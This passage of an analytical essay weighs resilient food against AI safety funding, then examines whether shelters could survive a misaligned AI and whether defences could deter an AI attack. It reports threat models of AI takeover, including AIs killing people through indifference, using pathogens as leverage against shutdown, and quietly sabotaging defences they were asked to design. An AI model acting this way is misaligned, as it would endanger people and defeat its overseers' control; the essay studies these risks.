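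Recovery is also only part of what *L* measures. Denkenberger's first comparison, in 2017, counted only the chance that civilization collapsed and never recovered. *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, the 2018 version, added two other kinds of lasting damage: a war might make later disasters such as global totalitarianism more likely, and it might leave people with worse values, which they could build into a powerful AI. Largely because of this change, the estimated cost-effectiveness of food relative to AI safety rose about tenfold, which moved food from behind AI safety to a lead of about 3 to 1 at the 100 millionth dollar. A large part of the case for resilient food therefore depends on harm to a civilization that does recover, which is even harder to estimate than the chance of recovery.

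### How long food preparations stay useful

Denkenberger and colleagues accept that advanced AI would cut short the usefulness of food preparations, because it would either destroy humanity or provide much better technology for surviving a failure of agriculture. Partly for this reason, they counted AI risk over a century but assumed that food preparations would stay useful for less time. However, Sandberg's average of 75 years for that period is based on how slowly industry replaces equipment, and an AI forecast could give a very different number.

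Cutting *T* from 75 years to 10 reduces Sandberg's ratio from 4 to about 0.5, which puts AI safety ahead by almost 2 to 1. In the survey version, cutting *T* from 20 years to 5 reduces the ratio from 6 to 1.5. The break-even point is about 19 years in Sandberg's version and a little over three in the survey version.

These figures make several simplifications:

- They use the shortcut *p* × *T* for the chance of war. In Sandberg's version the exact chance falls from 31% to 4.9%, so the benefit would fall by a factor of about 6.4 instead of 7.5.
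- They assume that preparations work from the first day. If a programme needed three years to finish, a ten-year window would leave only seven useful years.
- They leave the AI half of the model alone. With less time, a new AI safety researcher would do less work and attract fewer colleagues, so a dollar for AI safety might be worth less too.
- They treat the arrival of advanced AI as the end of the food problem. Somebody would still have to build the factories, and a war in the first few years could come before they were ready.

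They also treat the date as known. Suppose instead that there is a constant chance *h* each year that AI ends the usefulness of food preparations. The expected number of useful years is then

(1 − e^(−*hT*)) / *h*

If *h* is 10%, Sandberg's 75 years shrink to about 10 and the survey's 20 years to 8.6. Sandberg's ratio falls to about 0.5 and the survey's to about 2.6. Short AI timelines therefore reduce the ratio more in Sandberg's version, which seemed more cautious, because much of its benefit came from distant decades.

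A smaller chance of early AI reduces the value of food plans less than one might expect, because long timelines contribute most of the useful years even when they are less likely. If there is a 50% chance that AI makes food plans pointless after 10 years, and they otherwise last for 75, they last 42.5 years on average and Sandberg's ratio is still 2.3. A donor would have to be about 87% sure of the ten-year date to bring the ratio down to 1.

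### People saved from a war still face AI

If a food plan prevents a nuclear war from ruining the future, and misaligned AI ruins it thirty years later, the plan has saved many lives but none of the long-term future. The long-term gain should therefore be multiplied by 1 − *r*, where *r* is the chance that AI later destroys what the plan saved. Using both *r* and a shorter *T* doesn't double-count the risk from AI, because *T*, the plan's useful life, determines how many wars the plan is in time for, while *r* covers what happens after those wars.

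By itself this correction is modest. At Ord's figure of one in ten for AI risk this century, Sandberg's ratio falls from 4 to 3.6, and it would take an *r* of 75% to bring it down to 1. (Strictly, the gain from AI safety needs the reverse correction, since a nuclear war could ruin a future that AI safety had saved, but with Sandberg's inputs that is a reduction of only about 2%.)

A higher AI risk affects the value of AI safety much more than the value of resilience. The model puts the risk from AI at 5.4%, but if *r* is set to 10%, this figure should be 10% too. AI safety then becomes almost twice as valuable, provided the same effort still averts the same share of catastrophes. Making both changes reduces Sandberg's ratio to 1.9 and the survey's to 2.9.

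*r* may also be different after a war than before one. Denkenberger and colleagues point out that a nuclear war might collapse civilization before anyone built advanced AI, and that this could make later AI development go better or worse. A food plan that prevented the collapse would also keep AI development going. The plan might lower *r* if the collapse would have left survivors more divided and readier to take risks, or raise it if the collapse would have given people centuries to think more carefully about AI. The model treats the two catastrophes as independent, so it can't show whether the plan would raise or lower *r*.

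### Denkenberger's reply in 2026

In the discussion of *Introducing Impact List* (2026), Denkenberger thought that shorter AI timelines had not changed the 2022 result much. Denkenberger accepted that expected timelines had become much shorter and that the figures for the value of the next dollar were out of date. But the model had assumed that the world would spend only $3 billion on AI safety, and Denkenberger thought the total now looked likely to be far larger. Denkenberger also argued that the war in Ukraine and the destabilising effects of AI had raised the yearly risk of nuclear war, and that AI had made engineered pandemics more likely.

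This answer is reasonable in outline, but under the model's own assumptions it requires a large rise in AI safety spending. In Sandberg's version, cutting *T* from 75 years to 10 divides the value of food spending by 7.5. Because the model assumes logarithmic returns, total spending on AI safety would have to reach $22.5 billion to offset that. In the survey version, which cuts *T* from 20 years to 5, $12 billion would be enough. If the yearly chance of nuclear war had also doubled, the required total would fall to about $11 billion in Sandberg's version. It would fall less in the survey version, to about $8.6 billion, because most of the benefit there comes from food shortfalls.

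| Change to the model | Sandberg's version | Survey version |
|---|---|---|
| None (100 millionth dollar for food) | 4 | 6 |
| AI risk of 10%, in both halves of the comparison | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Useful life of 10 years (Sandberg) or 5 (survey) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both changes | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Both, with $30 billion spent on AI safety | 2.6 | 7.3 |

Food comes out ahead again in the last row, but only because of the assumption that AI safety money loses value in proportion to the total. If the extra billions paid for new kinds of work that a smaller field could not attempt, their value would fall more slowly. The higher pandemic risk is a weak argument for resilient food, since the model's food programme is for failed harvests. It is a better argument for ALLFED's separate project on pandemics. Denkenberger judged that the comparison had not changed much but presented no new run of the model, so the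 2022 ratios should no longer serve as current estimates in either direction.

### What outsiders estimate for the long-term future

In Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun* (2022), Marie Buhl estimates the value of pilot projects that would show how quickly people could expand resilient food production. A series of pilots would cost $10 million to $100 million. Her central estimate is a 0.01 percentage point reduction in existential risk for every $260 million spent, with a rough 70% interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion.

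The estimate starts with a 5–26% chance of a major nuclear war this century and an 11% chance that such a war causes a nuclear winter. Buhl puts the total existential risk from nuclear war this century at about 0.18%. The pilots have a 15–60% chance of giving governments or philanthropists strong food plans, and those plans would cut the existential risk from a nuclear winter by 5–30%.

Multiplying the middle of each range gives a cost nearer $50 million than $260 million. That is well within the interval, but it shows how imprecise the central figure is. Buhl's simulation gave a different answer on each run, sometimes a negative one, so Buhl took the median of eleven runs. The whole project took 15 to 20 hours, and Buhl, who was new to the subject, warned that the model probably contained errors.

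A cost of $260 million per 0.01 percentage points is about 4 × 10⁻¹³ of the future per dollar. Buhl describes ALLFED's estimates as about 100 times more optimistic. Sandberg's averages give 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, over 300 times the first figure.

Most of the disagreement is over *L*. Buhl puts the chance that a full-scale nuclear war would cause an existential catastrophe at 0.12–2%, while the survey's range for *L* is 1–90%. Nearly all of Buhl's range lies below 1.75%, the point below which food loses its lead in Sandberg's version. Buhl suspects that the survey's respondents considered every effect of a nuclear war, whereas the *Speedrun* covers mainly the food shortage. Buhl also expects a project of this kind to achieve two to five times less.

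Rethink Priorities wanted projects that could cut risk by 0.01 percentage points for $500 million or less. The pilots met that threshold but would have missed a stricter one of $100 million. Buhl thought they were worth doing but about a tenth as cost-effective as developing better protective equipment against pandemics, and recommended against starting a new organisation because better-qualified groups were already at work.

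A commenter on the *Speedrun* raised the possibility that *m* could be negative. The commenter estimated that preventing food shocks everywhere between 2024 and 2100 would improve humanity's future by about 0.4% on average, with a range from −0.7% to 2%. For 59 of the 145 countries analysed, however, the commenter estimated that preventing food shocks in that country alone would make humanity's future worse on average. The reasoning is that food aid would increase the influence of countries with weaker social and economic conditions, which the commenter assumed would make the long-term future worse. The commenter acknowledged that this assumption was very uncertain, and the argument ignores the effects of famine on a country's institutions. It is a weak reason to let people starve, but it shows how little is known about the long-term effects of a food plan.

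NunoSempere disagreed less with ALLFED about the long term than Buhl did. NunoSempere stood by even odds that the next dollar is better spent on food than on AI safety. The same inputs gave only a 15% chance that a whole $100 million food programme would beat AI safety, which NunoSempere thought too low. The remaining doubt was mostly about whether ALLFED could do the work well and at a reasonable cost. Some of NunoSempere's colleagues had a poor impression of ALLFED's research, and ALLFED had not answered a request for its staff numbers and budget. NunoSempere wanted independent experts to assess the work. Denkenberger said in 2026 that NunoSempere had since come to respect ALLFED more.

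The Impact List, a more recent source, uses a default cost for AI safety of $1.2 million per one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk. Denkenberger put the 2022 model's median for AI safety at $2.5 million, and Buhl's $260 million for food works out at $2.6 million for the same reduction. On these figures, food and AI safety are within about a factor of two of each other, much closer than the leads of 10 or 20 to 1 that the model gave for the average dollar.

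The Impact List assumes that a donation to a resilient-food organisation such as ALLFED achieves only a third as much per dollar as Buhl's pilots, or about $7.8 million for a one-in-a-million reduction. Denkenberger objected that ALLFED has received so little money that its next dollar should do more than the pilots' average dollar. The site's numbers are not fully independent evidence, because its maker started the food estimate from Buhl's and relied heavily on AI models to combine existing research.

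### If only present lives count

These disputes about recovery and the distant future don't matter to a donor who cares only about people alive now. Alexandrie and Eden note in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* that this view reverses Parfit's comparison, making the step from peace to a war that kills 99% of people far worse than the step from 99% to 100%. For this donor, a refuge for a few hundred people has almost no value, but a plan to feed billions keeps most of its value.

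The formula still works if *L* becomes the share of living people the catastrophe would kill. Suppose one nuclear war in five causes a winter that starves 60% of humanity, so famine kills an average of 12% per war. For the smaller shocks, *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food to address agricultural catastrophes globally* (Denkenberger, Pearce and colleagues, 2016) estimates that losing 10% of the world's harvest could kill about 500 million people, or roughly 6%. An AI catastrophe counts as killing everyone, as in the 2022 model, and all other inputs stay the same.

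With these numbers, the ratio at the 100 millionth dollar rises from 4 to about 16 in Sandberg's version and falls from 6 to about 2.4 in the survey version. Sandberg thought food shortfalls would do almost no lasting damage, but they would still kill hundreds of millions of people, so counting lives makes preparing for them much more valuable. The survey's respondents expected enormous lasting damage, and the benefit of preventing that damage no longer counts. If an AI takeover killed only half of humanity on average, as Redwood Research's author guesses, both ratios would double.

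Later AI risk also matters less here, because a person whom a food plan saves ten years before an AI catastrophe still gains ten years of life.

The strongest near-term estimate from outside ALLFED is for a campaign to press a few key governments to plan for distributing food, keeping trade open and adapting farming. CEARCH, the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research, calculated in 2024 that the campaign would cost about $1 million and prevent 6,000 deaths on average, or about $170 per life. CEARCH rates the campaign as around 30 times as cost-effective as a typical charity that GiveWell recommends. The experts CEARCH surveyed gave two people working for five years a 25% chance of achieving a significant policy change in one country.

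CEARCH's estimate depends much less on nuclear winter than ALLFED's estimates do. CEARCH puts the chance of an event that cools the land by at least 1°C at about 1 in 400 per year, mostly because of large volcanic eruptions, which have happened before. Most of the expected harm comes from cooling of 1–4°C. In that range, people could prevent most of the famine by eating crops that would otherwise feed animals, wasting less food and continuing to trade.

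CEARCH's earlier *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* took a very different view. It attributed over 95% of the threat to nuclear winter and examined a pilot study of a single resilient food. It estimated that the pilot would be 14 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities on average, but with a 53% chance of being less cost-effective than them. A few very good outcomes raised the average far above the typical result.

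The later figure may also be too high. Vasco Grilo, who gave CEARCH feedback on the analysis, argued in the discussion of *Resilience to nuclear and volcanic winter* that the campaign was only about 4 times as good as GiveWell's charities. CEARCH's estimate had already shrunk by about 90% during Grilo's review, and Grilo therefore expected it to shrink further. Grilo also thought that CEARCH relied too much on experts who work in the field and would naturally favour it. ALLFED replied that CEARCH had instead underestimated the campaign's value by understating the danger of nuclear war. CEARCH put the annual chance of a war with at least 100 nuclear explosions in the United States, Russia or China at 0.1%, compared with as much as 1% in some published work on nuclear conflict.

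Even if CEARCH is right, its result offers little support for seaweed farms or sugar factories. Grilo calculated that, under CEARCH's model, the campaign would save less than 1% as many lives if it improved only resilient foods, and not trade or the use of existing crops. ALLFED answered that some of these foods, such as seaweed and greenhouse crops, are already cheap enough to help in smaller crises, and that advocacy depends on prior research.

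The Impact List's default cost for AI safety is $137 per life. Denkenberger pointed out how close this is to CEARCH's $170, but the two figures use different units. The Impact List counts 80 years of healthy life as one life. CEARCH expects $100,000 to save 24,000 such years, or about $4 each, so 80 of them would cost about $330. AI safety would then cost less than half as much per life. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. The Impact List's default also covers the next 100 years, so it includes many people not yet born.

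Low costs like these apply to the next dollars spent and may rise as spending grows. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* includes a guess that the first percentage-point cut in existential risk might cost $10 billion and save present lives 20 times more cheaply than GiveWell's best charities. The next point might cost over $100 billion, which would make it less than twice as cost-effective as those charities at saving present lives. A donor who counts only present lives could therefore have good reason to fund the first stages of both food planning and AI safety, but switch to malaria nets much sooner than a longtermist would.

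## Whether people could survive a misaligned AI in a shelter

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told colleagues that they would build a bunker before releasing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that reasons at least as well as people do. He added that going into the bunker would be optional. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) takes the story from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which draws on interviews with some 90 current and former employees.

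Sutskever's stated reason for the bunker was that governments around the world would badly want AGI, so the scientists behind it would need protection. A bunker might protect them for a while. Some coverage presented it as protection from the AI itself. NDTV's *OpenAI Co-Founder's Doomsday Bunker Plan For AGI Apocalypse Revealed* describes a shelter against an end-of-the-world "rapture" brought on by AGI. But the word "rapture" came from another researcher, who was describing what Sutskever and some others believed AGI would bring. Hetzner and Ivanova quote nobody who expected the bunker to stop a hostile AI.

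### The argument against shelters

The usual argument that a shelter would fail against a misaligned AI combines five claims:

1. The AI wants people gone, or does not care whether they live.
2. It can find people who hide.
3. It persists, so they cannot wait for it to go away.
4. It changes the environment they need.
5. It controls the world they would have to rebuild.

The argument against shelters does not depend on all five claims, so refuting one is seldom enough to show that a shelter would work. If an indifferent AI made the Earth permanently uninhabitable, people in shelters would eventually die even if it never looked for them. If it left the environment alone but stayed in control, they might live for generations without restoring humanity's future.

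### Hostility or indifference

The best-known argument that a misaligned AI would kill people through indifference comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in 2025. They expect training to produce AI systems with strange goals that nobody chose. They compare this to people craving ice cream even though evolution favoured survival and reproduction, according to a summary in Lawfare, a website on law and national security. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's website, they argue that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. If so, an AI with nearly any goal would have a better use for the energy and materials that people depend on. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that "we tend to die as a side effect".

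In an earlier essay, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares adds a second motive. People who had built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could build another, which might seriously rival the first. Soares thinks getting rid of people would be easier for the AI than watching them closely enough to prevent this.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that killing everyone would gain the AI very little, and guessed that it would increase the AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on aims they barely care about. With so little at stake, even a faint wish to keep people alive or to be rid of them could decide what the AI does. Another commenter argued that several AI guards for every person would take few resources compared with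 keeping the person alive, which weakens Soares's point about rivals.

In the *Transcript* of a question-and-answer session with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would need to care about people only very slightly to spare them. The disagreement is over whether it would care at all. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a little is almost as hard as aligning it fully. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives about an 85% chance that it would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cared or because someone else, such as an alien civilization, would reward it for doing so. One reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance at no more than 10–15%. All of these views are guesses about the psychology of a system that does not exist.

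Even a small share of an AI's resources could also be more than it would give up to spare people. The same reader imagines an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. It would give up at most 8 million stars to avoid killing 8 billion people. But if it could reach a billion galaxies, a billionth of its resources would be an entire galaxy of perhaps 100 billion stars, which is over 10,000 times more than it would give up. Greenblatt expects that sparing people would take well below a billionth of the AI's resources, but in this example it would have to take less than a trillionth. The argument that an AI would spare people because doing so takes so few of its resources works much better if the AI values each extra star less once it has many.

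### Finding people who hide

Many sceptics of extinction concentrate on whether an AI could find everyone, although the case for indifference hardly depends on this. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, wrote in Scientific American that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for an AI to wipe out easily. He argued that communities would isolate themselves in a crisis, and that the AI would have to keep pursuing them after society had collapsed.

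*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a similar argument from participants in a forecasting contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who thought it would be incredibly difficult to kill all but 5,000 people. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, so a catastrophe that spared only the 150 people in Jebari's refuge, or the 1,800 in Horn's 300 shelters, would still count as extinction.

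Scattered villages are a better example for the sceptics than purpose-built refuges. A refuge is hard to hide because people have to design, supply and staff it, former occupants know where it is, and its machinery gives off heat. An AI that controlled the world would presumably have access to the world's records, so a refuge probably couldn't rely on secrecy. The AI might still leave a group it knew about alone if, as Turchin and Green suggest, removing the group was not worth the effort.

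### Waiting for it to end

Most catastrophes become less dangerous with time, as soot settles, radioactive material decays, and a disease that spreads between people runs out of people to infect. A misaligned AI could instead become more capable each year. The reactor in Jebari's refuge would run for 30 years, whereas Greenblatt's estimate of extinction counts any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years.

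The argument is also most open to challenge on whether the AI would persist. Vermeer points out that an AI trying to cause extinction would have to keep working without people to support it. It would also need human helpers who kept its plans hidden for long enough. If an AI wrecked the economy before it could run power stations and replace its chips, it might stop working. People in shelters could then come out into something like the aftermath of a pandemic or a nuclear war.

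A very capable AI should see this danger and wait until it no longer needed people, but it might not behave so sensibly. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin observes that when current AI systems defy people, they often seem to be hallucinating or acting out a malicious character rather than planning carefully. He concludes that an AI might kill everyone even if doing so badly harmed the AI itself. The same irrationality could also make it attack too early and fail.

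Greenblatt expects that failed takeover attempts might also kill many people, and notes that some measures could reduce these deaths even if they could not prevent a later takeover. Shelters and food stocks might well be among these measures. They would work as they do in other disasters, because the AI would no longer be there to interfere.

### An environment people cannot live in

According to AISafety.info, an AI could cover the Earth's surface with power plants and data centres and scorch it with their waste heat, or cool the planet far below freezing because computers run more efficiently in the cold. Soares adds that the Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the sun with energy collectors, even if it never touched the Earth itself. Christiano thinks damage to the climate from rapid industrial growth is more plausible and more important.

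The closest natural disaster is Salotti's 100 km comet, which would boil the oceans. In either case, an underground refuge would become harder to cool as its surroundings warmed. The surface would eventually become habitable again after a comet, whereas a growing industry could keep it hot indefinitely.

This claim assumes that the AI's industry would grow very large. One commenter on Soares's essay expects shortages of energy, space, materials and cooling to slow that growth, though nobody knows whether they would do so before the Earth became uninhabitable. An AI might also not seek rapid growth. Greenblatt replies that if several AIs shared power, rapid growth would happen if even one of them sought it, unless the others stopped it. Greenblatt estimates about a 15% chance that industrial expansion after a takeover would cause extinction, and about a 25% chance that it would kill a large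 share of people.

### Control of the world outside

A refuge is supposed to help people recover, which may be what an AI would be least willing to allow. AISafety.info accepts that an AI might ignore remote groups because they posed no threat, but only until they started to rebuild civilization. Soares's argument about rivals similarly implies that an AI might leave a small, poor group in peace but would have a reason to act if the group began making computers.

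Rebuilding makes survivors of a nuclear war safer, but it could put survivors in more danger if a misaligned AI were still in control. The AI could prevent a full recovery without killing them, by letting the population grow but stopping people from making advanced technology.

### How many people a takeover might kill

Estimates of the death toll vary widely, even among people who worry about AI. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI would kill everyone.

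| Estimate | Expected result of an AI takeover |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Almost certainly extinction |
| Levin | About 89% of people die on average |
| Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's notes | About 50% of people die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction |
| Christiano, replying to Soares | About a 50% chance of billions of deaths |

Greenblatt reaches 25% by adding three causes of extinction: industrial expansion (15%), a deliberate wish to kill people or do something equally bad to them (4%), and the fight for control itself (5%). In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average:

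0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 51%

Levin objects that the death toll would probably be either very low or close to total. People who saw the oceans start to boil would fight back, so the AI would either lose early or have a reason to kill everyone left. Armies, hospitals and power grids also limit deaths until they fail, and then deaths can rise suddenly. Levin compares this to airliner accidents. About half of fatal accidents kill everyone on board, and few kill something like 35% or 50%. The comparison is weak, because passengers share one cabin and humanity is spread across the planet.

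Part of the gap between Levin and Greenblatt may come from what they count as a takeover. Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence leaves nobody alive or only a few people in zoo-like captivity, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures cover all outcomes, not only takeovers. If the middle group loses half its people on average, the 89% follows from treating the first two groups as takeovers and leaving out the third:

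(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) ≈ 89%

That would exclude takeovers that killed hardly anyone. If those made up a third of the 63%, Levin's figure would fall to about 57%, close to Greenblatt's.

A refuge could affect human survival only if a misaligned AI killed between 99% and 100% of people. If it killed few people, nobody would need a refuge to survive, and if it killed everyone, the occupants would die too. Even if it killed 99%, 80 million people would remain, and another 150 in a refuge would make little difference. In the comments on Soares's essay, Greenblatt gave figures that imply about a 17% chance of a death toll in that range after a takeover, but later thought deaths on that scale notably less likely. In most such cases, the AI would still be in charge.

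### Living on without control

An AI might also keep some people alive deliberately. Greenblatt suggests that an AI with only a slight motive to do this could still boil the oceans and house the survivors in a shelter. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an online survey from December 2025, includes a similar scenario in which an AI saves about a thousand people in a bunker while its expansion overheats the Earth, and their descendants eventually repopulate the planet.

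In both cases the AI runs the shelter and decides who enters and when anyone may leave. A shelter that people had built beforehand would add little, since the AI could make a better one using a negligible share of its resources. An existing shelter might help more if the AI had only a very faint preference for human survival. Greenblatt thinks such an AI might never act on that preference, much as large organisations neglect easy aims that are unrelated to their main work. A refuge that already worked would leave the AI less to do, but it would still have to protect the refuge from the effects of its own industry.

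Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI that cared a little about humans would probably not give them a good future. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they imagine one AI that alters people to suit its tastes, as humans might remove painful parasites from nature if they could, and another that holds humanity to the values of the 2020s forever, however much people outgrow them. They offer these as examples of the many ways that caring about humans would turn out badly, not as predictions. They also doubt that an AI would protect people as conservationists protect wildlife. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, they describe the wish to preserve nature as a quirk of human psychology that an AI probably would not share.

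If people live comfortably but an AI makes the important decisions, how much humanity has lost depends on what makes the future valuable. If its value depends on how much of the universe people can use, and the AI leaves them a billionth of it, *L* is 0.999999999. If most of the value lies in good lives on Earth, the loss could be much smaller. About 80% of the 21 people who answered the survey's question on the meaning of "doom" did not count disempowerment as doom. One respondent thought an AI in control might still help to end poverty and ageing. Another counted even a gentle takeover as doom, because people could no longer settle other parts of the universe. The survey is far too small to show what most people think, but these answers show that the usual assumption of an *L* close to 1 is a judgement about values as well as a forecast.

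This disagreement does not strengthen the case for refuges. A refuge has no effect on whether the AI treats people well, so *m* stays close to zero whether the loss is large or small.

Some people also expect humans to lose control gradually. Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, considers both a sudden takeover by a rogue AI and a slow loss of power that could also end in extinction. In the slow version, there might never be a day when it made sense to enter a shelter. Krueger calls all other efforts at resilience "meaningless if humanity goes extinct" and wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Those efforts would indeed be meaningless for the long-term future if extinction followed, but a food plan that saved people from a famine decades before any takeover would not be meaningless.

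### What a refuge would need

The people in a refuge would have to outlast the AI or take back control from it. They could outlast it only if it lost control for some other reason, such as failing to maintain its machines. To take back control, they would need some advantage that billions of people had lacked even with armies, factories and governments. Hanson's hunter-gatherers would have no such advantage. A refuge full of AI engineers might have a better chance, but it would also look like the kind of threat that Soares thinks an AI would remove.

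Distance would not solve the problem either. A colony on Mars would be harder to reach than a mine, but AISafety.info expects an AI's industry to keep growing until it runs short of matter and energy throughout the solar system. The colony might also depend on equipment from Earth, which the AI would control.

None of the refuge and shelter proposals in the earlier sections explains how occupants would regain control from an AI, which is consistent with Beckstead classing runaway AI as overkill.

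The one remaining case where a refuge could help is an AI that can kill nearly everyone outside but can't keep itself going. If one AI catastrophe in 20 were like this, and a refuge led to recovery in half of them, it would lead to recovery in 2.5% of all AI catastrophes, which is its mitigation share *m*. A $100 million measure that lasted 20 years would need an *m* of only 2% to match the first section's nuclear programme. Jebari's $2 billion refuge would need about 27%, even if it lasted 30 years. Horn's 300 shelters, whose materials would cost about $14 million, would need only about 0.3% if they lasted 20 years.

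Nobody has evidence for a figure as high as one in 20. An AI that failed sooner would probably leave many millions of survivors, who would need food, clean air and working hospitals far more than a few hundred people emerging from a refuge.

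## Resilience that makes an AI attack less likely to succeed

Shelters and food stocks offer very little once a misaligned AI controls the world, but similar preparations could matter earlier, while the AI is still judging whether an attack would succeed. In the formula from the first section, the benefit of most resilience measures comes from *m*, the share of the long-term loss that they prevent. A measure that defeated or deterred an AI's attack would instead lower *p*, the chance that the catastrophe happens, so it could be worth paying for even if it helped nobody after a takeover.

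### Deterrence by denial

In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie suggested that an AI might gamble on crippling humanity with biological weapons and rebuilding afterwards, attacking again if the first attack did not reach everyone. Pandemic defences could make that gamble less appealing, which Snyder-Beattie called "deterrence by denial".

Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. The more familiar approach, deterrence by punishment, means threatening the attacker with retaliation, as nuclear-armed states do to each other. Punishment is poorly suited to deterring an AI takeover, because a successful takeover would leave nobody able to retaliate.

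Governments have a further reason to avoid contagious weapons, since the disease could spread to their own people, whereas an AI can't fall ill. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that even threatening to release a pathogen would give an AI a strong bargaining position against people who wanted to shut it down. Good pandemic defences would weaken the threat as well as the attack.

Denial also has to be affordable. Snyder-Beattie thinks a nuclear attacker can get through no matter how much the defender spends, but that fairly cheap measures work against pathogens, at least for long enough to develop medicines. The respirators and clean rooms described earlier are examples.

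Deterrence only works on an attacker that weighs its chances sensibly. The Soviet Union spent heavily on smallpox weapons despite the danger to itself, and Levin has observed that AI systems that defy people often seem confused rather than calculating. Defences could still defeat an irrational attack, but they would not discourage it. Deterrence also requires the AI to know about the defences, but making a stockpile public gives the AI a chance to plan around it.

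### When an attack would look like a bad bet

In another 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt said an AI that killed most people would need its own industrial base to keep running, staffed either by robots or by people it had won over or enslaved. It would also have to protect its robots from people who suspected it of the attack, and deal with any armed survivors. Greenblatt still thinks this route is technically feasible for AIs only about as capable as humans, if they are fast and very well coordinated.

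The number of survivors, and how well organised they are, would therefore affect the AI's decision. If respirators kept 30 million essential workers healthy, as Snyder-Beattie's plan intends for the United States, governments, armies and power companies could keep working and hunt for the AI's machines. Another 150 people in an underground refuge would hardly affect the AI's prospects, so protecting large numbers of people where they already live and work is a better deterrent.

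A simple model shows when those measures would change the AI's decision. Let *w* be the AI's chance of success if it attacks now. Success is worth 1 to the AI, failure is worth 0, and waiting is worth *u* on the same scale. The AI attacks if

*w* > *u*

Suppose better defences cut *w* from 0.9 to 0.6. An AI with a *u* of 0.7 would have attacked before but now waits. An AI with a *u* of 0.5 still attacks, but its chance of failure rises from 10% to 40%. An AI with a *u* of 0.95 would have waited even without the better defences.

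Greenblatt's reasons for an AI to strike early all lower *u*: rival AIs might get ahead of it, people might improve their safeguards, or it might be impatient. A newer model with different goals might also replace it. The main reason to wait is that AI systems may control more of the economy and the armed forces each year, which would make a later attack easier.

### Buterin's case for partial failure

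Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a fuller case for defence in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its two endings, a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030, and drones kill the few survivors, including people in bunkers and on submarines. Buterin objects that the AI in this story acquires enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though medicine in the same story cures cancer and ageing by 2029.

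Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4. Tests that told people within hours that they were infected could cut it by 3, and stronger immune defences in the airways by 1.5. Together that is

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Measles is among the most infectious diseases known, and one case typically infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. Cutting transmission 18-fold would reduce even the higher figure to one new infection per case, the point at which an outbreak stops growing. The estimate is rough and depends partly on technology that researchers are still developing, but no single measure has to be close to perfect.

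These measures would not stop mirror bacteria or small armed drones. Buterin thinks neither could give an AI a sudden and complete victory, and that people could more easily find defences against them. A biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. Buterin claims only that a high chance of even partial failure would strongly deter an AI that already held a powerful position, which means a high *u* in the simple model.

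The argument holds only if local authorities that the AI does not control run physical security, the AI cannot disable everyone's defences at once by hacking them, and it does not control public information so completely that nobody tries to prepare. Buterin expects defenders to eventually have the advantage over hackers, because software developers with equally good AI tools could find the flaws in their programs before releasing them. He acknowledges that this is more optimistic than the prevailing view among security experts.

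Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a trustworthy rival AI could foil any particular attack if it prepared carefully. But he expected power to be too concentrated by then, and feared that a rival even six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson replied in the discussion that six months might not matter much if physical infrastructure takes years to build. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, expected misaligned AIs to join forces against humanity and divide the gains. Having many competing companies would then help only if at least one had a trustworthy AI.

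Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group behind *AI 2027* has since called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries. Both changes would make Buterin's conditions easier to meet.

Abram Demski raised a harder problem in the same 2025 discussion. In the scenario, people would rely on AI to develop the new defences, and the best AIs would all be on the same side. Those AIs could leave out any defence that threatened their plans, or produce a poor version of it. Davidson suggested that human experts could list the 50 best projects themselves and check whether the AI had left out any good ones. Kokotajlo doubted that this check would reveal much, since people would struggle to tell sabotage from an ordinary disagreement over priorities.

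Demski's objection applies strongly to defences that only an advanced AI could design, but much less to rubber respirators already in a warehouse or filters already in a building. This gives governments a reason to put simple defences in place before they depend on AI to make them.

### Preparing to lose electricity and industry

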